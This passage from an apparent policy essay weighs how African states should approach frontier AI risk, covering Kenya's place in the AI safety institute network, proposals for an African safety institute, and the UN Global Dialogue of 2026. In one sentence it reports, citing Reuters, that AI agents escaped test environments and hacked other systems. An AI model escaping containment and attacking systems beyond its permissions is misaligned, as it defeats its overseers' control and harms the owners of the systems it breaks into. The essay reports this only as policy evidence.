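On this view, frontier safety could become another means of foreign control. If a few governments decide which models are dangerous, they also decide who gets them. The American order of June 2026 is the best evidence for this worry. Washington cited security reasons for it, and Rwanda's developers lost access to Anthropic's newest models without having a say.

People who want more attention to frontier risk often depend on foreign money. A Canadian think tank with government support published the paper by Abungu and colleagues, and Canadian and British aid paid for the work of Segun and colleagues. This proves little, since European donors also paid for Kenya's strategy, which is mostly about adoption.

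The campaigners want a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that poses a high risk to human rights, including spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons. This moratorium would be stricter than most safety frameworks. They also propose a public computing centre, a "CERN for AI", to give researchers in poorer countries an alternative to relying on a few companies. The centre would reduce the concentration of power but would need its own checks against misuse.

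### Where they part

| View | Likelihood of severe harm | What a state that builds no frontier models can do | What attention costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption first | Low or distant | Very little | Officials and money that clinics and schools need |
| Present harms first | Already here, in milder forms | A lot, through existing regulators | Little, if it builds on their work |
| Cross-border danger | Uncertain, but high enough to act on | Little at home, more in coalitions | Small beside the possible loss |
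| Foreign control | Depends on who holds the power | Refuse bad terms and demand a share of control | High if it means adopting others' rules |

Evidence from 2026 makes severe harm from frontier AI look more likely than it did two years earlier. Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking ability. Munga lists cyber incidents involving AI agents among the harms now on the rise. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents show that containment can fail, but not how often a failure would lead to disaster, let alone to one in an African city such as Lusaka.

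Abungu and colleagues doubt that domestic measures will achieve much, because users could get round a national ban with a VPN and the data centres that run the models may be abroad. These are good arguments against bans, but they don't apply to the conditions that a central bank sets for banks or a ministry writes into its contracts. They also wrote that, to their knowledge, no regulator in the global South had investigated the use of AI. But in 2023 Senegal's data commission had refused a company's request to monitor its staff by facial recognition.

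Their recommendations are modest: governments should appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, address its risks in national and regional policies, and form coalitions to press companies and Western governments. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, had already asked whether countries outside the AI race could influence it. African states hold more than a quarter of the votes in the UN General Assembly, which gives them real influence in negotiations between governments but much less over foreign AI companies.

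Suppose Kenya spent $1 million a year on a small team for frontier risk. A disaster at the threshold that Ireri and colleagues propose, 5 per cent of GDP, would cost Kenya about $6.5 billion. The team would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a disaster by 1 in 6,500, or about 0.015 percentage points.

Whether that is plausible depends on the starting risk. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the team has to remove only about 1.5 per cent of it to cover its cost. If it is 1 in 10,000, even removing all of it would save an average of $650,000 a year, less than the team costs. The comparison should also allow for better uses of the money. If $1 million spent on clinics would bring $5 million in benefits, the team would have to cut a 1-in-100 risk by about 8 per cent to match that, which would be hard for a few people in Nairobi.

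If twenty countries of Kenya's size shared the cost of the team, it would need to reduce each country's risk by only a twentieth as much to justify the expense. Sharing the team would also ease the shortage of specialists, which matters more than the money. A ministry with three AI specialists gives up a third of them if it assigns one to frontier risk.

Most African ministries are right to spend most of their effort on adoption and present harms, but they should not leave frontier risk entirely to others. A small shared team would be better than fifty-five separate units, most of which would consist of one official with other duties.

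### Kenya's seat in the safety institute network

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, represented the country at the network's launch in the United States in November 2024. Segun and colleagues list the other members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, all of which had set up their own institutes by 2025.

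Kenya joined with an envoy, and its government has yet to create the institute its strategy promises. Membership has still brought some benefit, because Kenyans wrote tasks and judged answers for joint tests, some of them in Kiswahili. Without an institute, though, the experience stays with the individuals who took part.

The seat also belongs to Kenya, not to the continent. Countries such as Nigeria and Ethiopia can learn from the tests only what the network publishes or Kenya chooses to share. Kenya could brief the other members of the East African Community after each exercise, which would take an afternoon.

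### Proposals for an African institute

Segun and colleagues propose a five-point plan:

1. Base AI safety policy on the human rights of the people most at risk.
2. Set up an African AI safety institute.
3. Teach the public about AI and its risks.
4. Build early warning systems for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
5. Hold a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

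The institute would test models built in Africa, study regional risks and represent the continent abroad. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, which matters more than testing African models because those carry the least frontier risk. The plan gives no budget, host country or opening date. Two of its contributors, Joanna Wiaterek and Cecil Abungu, have also joined Chinasa Okolo in suggesting a regional taskforce under the African AI Council. The taskforce would probably be cheaper and could start sooner.

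The early warning system would scan social media, messaging and radio in real time for dangerous content. It needs more thought because a government could use it against critics by labelling a protest disinformation, and Segun and colleagues warn that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition. An independent body would have to run the system, and private messages should be excluded.

The best idea in the plan is to have the forum negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 African Union members. Rwanda got teaching licences from Anthropic but no published commitment to test the company's models in Kinyarwanda. A larger group of customers would have a better chance of getting that kind of commitment.

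### Research groups

Most African research on frontier safety happens outside government. Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi whose members include students at Strathmore University. Researchers from the Equiano Institute and the Global Center on AI Governance helped write the five-point plan, along with people from universities in South Africa and Ghana.

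The field is very small. Abungu co-wrote the two papers on why poorer countries should care about frontier risk and what they can do about it, as well as the five-point plan and the study of African safety tests. Segun and colleagues acknowledge that members of the diaspora do much of the research. These researchers have produced arguments and proposals that a ministry could use, but no African government is known to have appointed the kind of expert group on frontier AI that Abungu and colleagues recommended two years ago.

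### The UN Global Dialogue of July 2026

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 so that every member state could take part. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants and representatives of more than 170 countries, according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026).

The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) explains that the Dialogue can develop shared norms and, if governments agree, lead to UN resolutions. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the meeting ended with calls for an inclusive and beneficial governance system, which would not require any government to change anything. A scientific panel of 40 experts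 also presented a report on AI's opportunities and risks, which could help states that cannot afford their own assessments.

Africans had pressed for a place in the discussion beforehand. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance* that Omar Hilale, Morocco's ambassador to the UN, asked for an inclusive global framework. Research ICT Africa wanted African delegations to arrive with one position based on the African Union's strategy, so that none would negotiate alone with the large powers.

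There appears to be no public text of an African Union statement to the meeting, so it is hard to judge whether the delegations did this. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) presents the strategy as an example of how African states can agree on priorities before negotiations reach their final stages. It also points out that a few actors can control infrastructure, agendas and concepts even when participation is wide. Even a united African delegation relying on the strategy could have made detailed demands about data and investment but almost none about the most capable models.

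The African Union has named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, its champion for AI and digital health. Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* questions whether the AU can turn that appointment into binding policy. Abiy is also unlikely to make frontier risk a priority, since he worries more about African inaction than about AI.

African leaders have more seats in a newer body, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecoms agency launched on 2 July. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, is co-chair, and the 40 members include the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and the African Union's infrastructure commissioner. Munga notes that the African policymakers are the largest group from any region. The commission is meant to find practical ways to build trust, innovation and skills, which suits the adoption-first view. Its predecessor,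 a commission on broadband, made more than seventy recommendations in fifteen years and missed several of its main targets.

The commission, the Dialogue, the scientific panel and another UN forum on digital cooperation all met in Geneva that month. A country with two AI specialists could not follow them all. The African Union could assign each forum to one or two member states and require them to send the others a short written report, which would cost less than sending 55 delegations to every meeting.
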